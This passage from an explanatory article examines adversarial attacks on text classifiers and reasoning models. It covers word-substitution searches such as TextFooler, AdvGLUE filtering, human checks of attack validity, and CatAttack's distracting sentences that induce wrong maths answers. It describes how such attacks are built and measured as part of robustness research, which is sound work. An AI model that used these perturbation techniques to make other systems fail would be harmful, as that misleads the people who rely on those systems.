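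The size of the drops is much harder to interpret. The filter discarded rewrites that any of the three search models could handle, and nobody knows how often text like the remaining rewrites occurs ordinarily. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the setting as "approximately worst-case", which is right, but it was the worst case mainly for models other than the ones being tested.

Rewrites that fool one model often fail to fool another. Xu and colleagues ran attacks on three small sentiment classifiers and then gave the altered reviews to BERT. TextFooler's reviews scored best on most of the quality measures but were the least effective against BERT. TextFooler had changed as few words as it could and stopped as soon as the original classifier slightly preferred the wrong label, so the weakness it exploited may be too narrow to matter much to other models.

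### Why a search collects invalid variants

The search stops when the model's answer differs from the original answer key. This can happen because the model made a mistake, or because the rewrite changed the correct answer and the model answered the new question correctly. The program records a success in both cases.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, give a very clear example. The original sentence is "the acting is amateurish", which the classifier correctly labels negative. These are three of the successful rewrites:

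| Rewritten word | Classifier's new label | True label |
|---|---|---|
| "amateirish" | Positive, 82.1% confidence | Negative |
| "aateurish" | Positive, 91.2% confidence | Negative |
| "enthusiastic" | Positive, 62.3% confidence | Positive |

The misspellings expose a real weakness, since most readers would still recognise the word. With "enthusiastic", the classifier is right and the recorded label no longer applies.

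A perfect model would fail only in this last way. Suppose a program tries up to 100 rewrites of each item, and each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of changing the true answer while passing the similarity check. If the model always gives the new correct answer, the program will still succeed on 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of the items.

Real models also make some mistakes on valid rewrites. The share of invalid variants among the successes then follows the same formula as the share of spurious failures in the section on answer keys. With the 1% rate of changed answers, it gives these results:

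| Model's error rate on valid rewrites | Items on which the search succeeds | Successes that are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 91% |
| 0% | 63% | 100% |

If researchers had instead rewritten each item once without consulting the model, 1% of the variants would be invalid. At least half of the search's results are invalid because it discards nearly all the valid rewrites. The search also hides most of the difference between the models. Dividing the true error rate by ten lowers the search's success rate only from 87% to 67%.

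These figures assume that the program tries rewrites at random, but most programs keep the edits that reduce the model's confidence in the old label. With a competent sentiment classifier, the surest way to reduce confidence in a "negative" label is to make the review more positive. Selecting edits this way can therefore lead the program towards rewrites that reverse the correct answer.

Requiring a rewrite to fool several models doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A rewrite that exploits a narrow weakness in one classifier often won't fool the others, but one that actually turns a bad review into a good one should change every competent classifier's prediction.

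### What human reviewers found

Reviewers have checked attacks in quite different ways, and their answers measure different things:

| Study | What the reviewers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Average of 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack |
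| Xu and colleagues | Answered "Is snippet B a good paraphrase of snippet A?", "How natural does the text read?" and "What is the sentiment of the text?" | Attacks often failed to preserve the sentiment |
| Asthana and colleagues | Rated the altered text alone from 1 to 5, where 5 was strongly positive or strongly toxic | Label preserved in 48 to 52% of sentiment examples and about 81% of abuse examples |
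| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Did the original task on the altered text, five people per example | About 90% of candidates removed, by automatic and human checks combined |

Morris and colleagues had people rate whether rewrites from two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, kept the original meaning. Ten people rated each of 100 successful rewrites for every combination of attack and dataset. Neither attack reached the target average of 4, which means people agree that the meaning is the same. The two attacks' averages aren't directly comparable, because TextFooler's covers three datasets and GeneticAttack's covers only IMDB, where TextFooler averaged 3.41. Morris and colleagues also argue that the usual question, whether two texts are "similar", is too generous to attacks, because people tend to call two sentences similar when most of the words match.

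A rewritten text can get a low rating for meaning and still have the correct label. In a film review, "motorbike" is not a synonym for "ride", but swapping one for the other doesn't by itself turn praise into criticism. Asking raters about sentiment is therefore a better check on whether the answer key is still valid.

Xu and colleagues asked judges about the sentiment of 50 altered reviews for each attack and strength setting, using the three attacks that had done best on automatic measures. They concluded that the attacks in a sense "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the review. One result does not fully fit that conclusion. For TextFooler and one other attack, judges agreed with the original sentiment more often when the attack was stronger, though with only 50 reviews in each group, that could be chance.

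TCAB is much larger, with 5,581 altered texts and five reviewers for each. The twelve attack methods targeted BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with up to 500 queries per text. Overall, 67.6% of the labels stayed the same. Abusive comments may have kept their labels more often because they tend to contain several insults, so replacing one leaves the others.

Asthana and colleagues took the median of the five ratings for each text with a positive or negative label and counted the label as lost if the median was exactly 3, the middle of the scale. The figures near 50% for sentiment therefore don't measure how many rewrites reversed the label, since some of these texts were probably just vague. Short sentences about films can also be ambiguous before anyone alters them, but reviewers rated only altered texts, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with the recorded labels of unaltered ones.

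The classifiers had real weaknesses, even with a generous allowance for invalid rewrites. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences and phrases, TextFooler succeeded on 94% of the texts it tried, and reviewers upheld the original label for 43% of the successes they checked. If that sample is typical, the program found a valid rewrite that the classifier got wrong for about 40% of the texts. The share of texts with such a rewrite could be higher, because the program stops at its first success even if that rewrite is invalid.

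Automatic filters made most of the removals behind AdvGLUE's 90% figure. They removed about 60 to 80% of the candidates for not fooling all three models or for changing too many words. Of those that remained, about 30 to 40% failed because fewer than four of the five annotators agreed, and about 20 to 30% because the annotators' label differed from the original. Changed labels therefore account for at most about 12 in every 100 candidates, although the abstract attributes the removals to rewrites that changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

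However, half or more of the rewrites that people judged failed. This figure is more worrying because those rewrites had already passed the automatic checks. Some ambiguity also remained in the finished set, where a randomly chosen annotator disagreed with the majority on 8 to 15% of the rewrites produced by the attacks, depending on the task. As with invalid variants, this ambiguity matters most for strong models.

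### Stricter limits on similarity

One remedy is to allow only very close rewrites. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole original text and its rewrite, and added a grammar checker. They chose both similarity limits by asking people which changes preserved the meaning.

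| Dataset | Attack success, original → strict limits | Meaning rating, original → strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% → 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% → 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% → 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |

On two natural language inference datasets, the attack's success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% on one and 14.8% on the other. The limit on word similarity mattered most. With only the other two checks in place, the attack succeeded on 53 to 87% of items, depending on the dataset. Removing the grammar checker changed the success rate by less than two percentage points.

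Both columns change because the strict version of TextFooler blocks word swaps that alter the meaning of the text. This removes invalid successes and greatly lowers the success rate. For example, one review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and the original TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", which makes the verdict much kinder. The strict version could not make that swap and found no other way to change BERT's answer.

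A strict limit also blocks good paraphrases that use very different words, so more than 5 to 15% of the items may have a valid rewrite that fools BERT. A few of the remaining successes may be invalid, because an average rating of about 4 allows for some examples that change the meaning. The strict figures are a better estimate than the original ones of BERT's weakness to very small changes of wording, but they don't cover paraphrase in general.

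In one example from the strict search, a review advises the reader to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" was enough to make BERT label it positive.

### Searches on reasoning models

The search methods above suit classifiers, which assign one of a few labels and usually output a probability for each. A reasoning model writes a long solution, and a commercial service may return only the text. The search program can then check whether the answer was right but not how close the model came to a mistake, so it has much less information to guide its next rewrite. Newer methods use a second language model to propose rewrites and often a third to judge them.

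CatAttack, which Rajeev and colleagues presented in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), also saves money by searching on a cheaper model. It looked for short additions that made DeepSeek-V3 answer mathematics problems wrongly. The researchers then tried them on stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The best-known addition is a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. According to the paper, putting it at the end of a problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

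This design reduces the risk of invalid variants. CatAttack adds the same sentence to the end of every problem, so a person has to judge it only once, and a sentence about how much cats sleep is very unlikely to change the answer to an algebra problem. A reader is also unlikely to take it as a hint, as they might reasonably take the clause about small kiwis. That objection applies more to another of CatAttack's additions, which misleadingly asks whether the answer could be around 175. An error there might reflect too much trust in the user instead of distraction.

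"More than doubled" could describe a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2.5%, which would matter little to most users, or from 20% to 50%, which would be a serious fault. For any claim of this kind, the two error rates matter more than their ratio. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 also date from around the start of 2025, so the result is a weak guide to the reasoning models of 2026.

AR-Checker, a 2025 method by Hou and colleagues that automatically stress-tests mathematical problem solving, stays closer to the classic loop. Language models rewrite a problem and check the rewrite over several rounds, producing separate variants for each tested model. Fresh variants make it harder for a model to benefit from having seen the benchmark in training. The disadvantage is that two models' scores come from different questions.

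Random variation is also a problem for any search on a model that samples its answers. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong 5% of the time, however the problem is worded. A program that tries 20 rewrites has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one wrong answer, and will attribute the error to that rewrite's wording. If the rewrite is run again, the model will solve it 95% of the time.

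Rerunning the original items as many times as the search tried rewrites is a useful control here too. Researchers can also retest every successful rewrite with new samples and report only the error rate on those samples. They should leave out the answers that ended the search, because the program selected the rewrites for those wrong answers.

### Rare failures and everyday reliability

Search is most valuable when failures are rare. If a model fails on one in 1,000 valid rewordings of a problem, a fixed set of ten variants has only about a 1% chance of including a failure. A program that first identifies the words the model depends on can find one far sooner.

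The methods used in AdvGLUE included TextFooler and a set of fixed rules that rewrite a sentence without changing what it entails. On SST-2, the rules changed the answer for 0.6% of the items that the models had got right, while TextFooler did so for 95.4%. After filtering, the rules produced a usable failure for 0.2% of the items and TextFooler for 9.0%. The gap is partly because the rules apply only to sentences of certain forms, but a researcher who tried only the rules would still have had almost no failures to study.

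A single valid failure is also enough to refute a strong claim. If a developer says that a classifier's answer never depends on whether a word is singular or plural, the review containing "films" disproves this, however unusual that review is. The developer is making a *worst-case* claim, which is false if any permitted edit causes a failure. Worst-case accuracy over a fixed set of variants, as defined earlier, is a much weaker version because it covers only those variants.

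When an adversarial search finds no failures, some may still exist. On one set of restaurant and business reviews, Xu and colleagues could not lower a classifier's accuracy below about 87% with TextFooler, whatever settings they tried. HotFlip, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients, lowered it to 70.8% on the same reviews, so TextFooler had missed failures, at least by HotFlip's own count. To establish that no failure exists, researchers would have to check every permitted edit or prove a bound mathematically.

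Everyday reliability is an *average-case* property because it depends on how often people's actual wordings lead to an error, which an adversarial search doesn't measure. If a model gets 1% of valid rewordings wrong, spread evenly over all the items, people will get the right answer 99% of the time, but a program that can try 500 independent rewordings of each item will find an error on 99% of the items.

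BERT's accuracy on IMDB falls to 3.5% under attack, but this does not imply that it would misjudge 96.5% of the reviews people write. The attack figure would be closer to everyday experience if users had a motive to look for failures, as a seller might when trying to get a fake review past a filter. Most people who ask a model to solve a problem want the right answer and have no reason to try hundreds of versions of the problem until the model gets one wrong.

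A researcher who finds a rare failure can still estimate how often it occurs. The review with "films" suggests the hypothesis that changing singular nouns to plural affects BERT's sentiment predictions. The researcher can test this with a fixed transformation by making the same change in several hundred new reviews, checking that the labels still hold, and counting the predictions that flip in each direction. The new reviews have to be separate from those used in the search, because the search kept only the ones where the change flipped the prediction.
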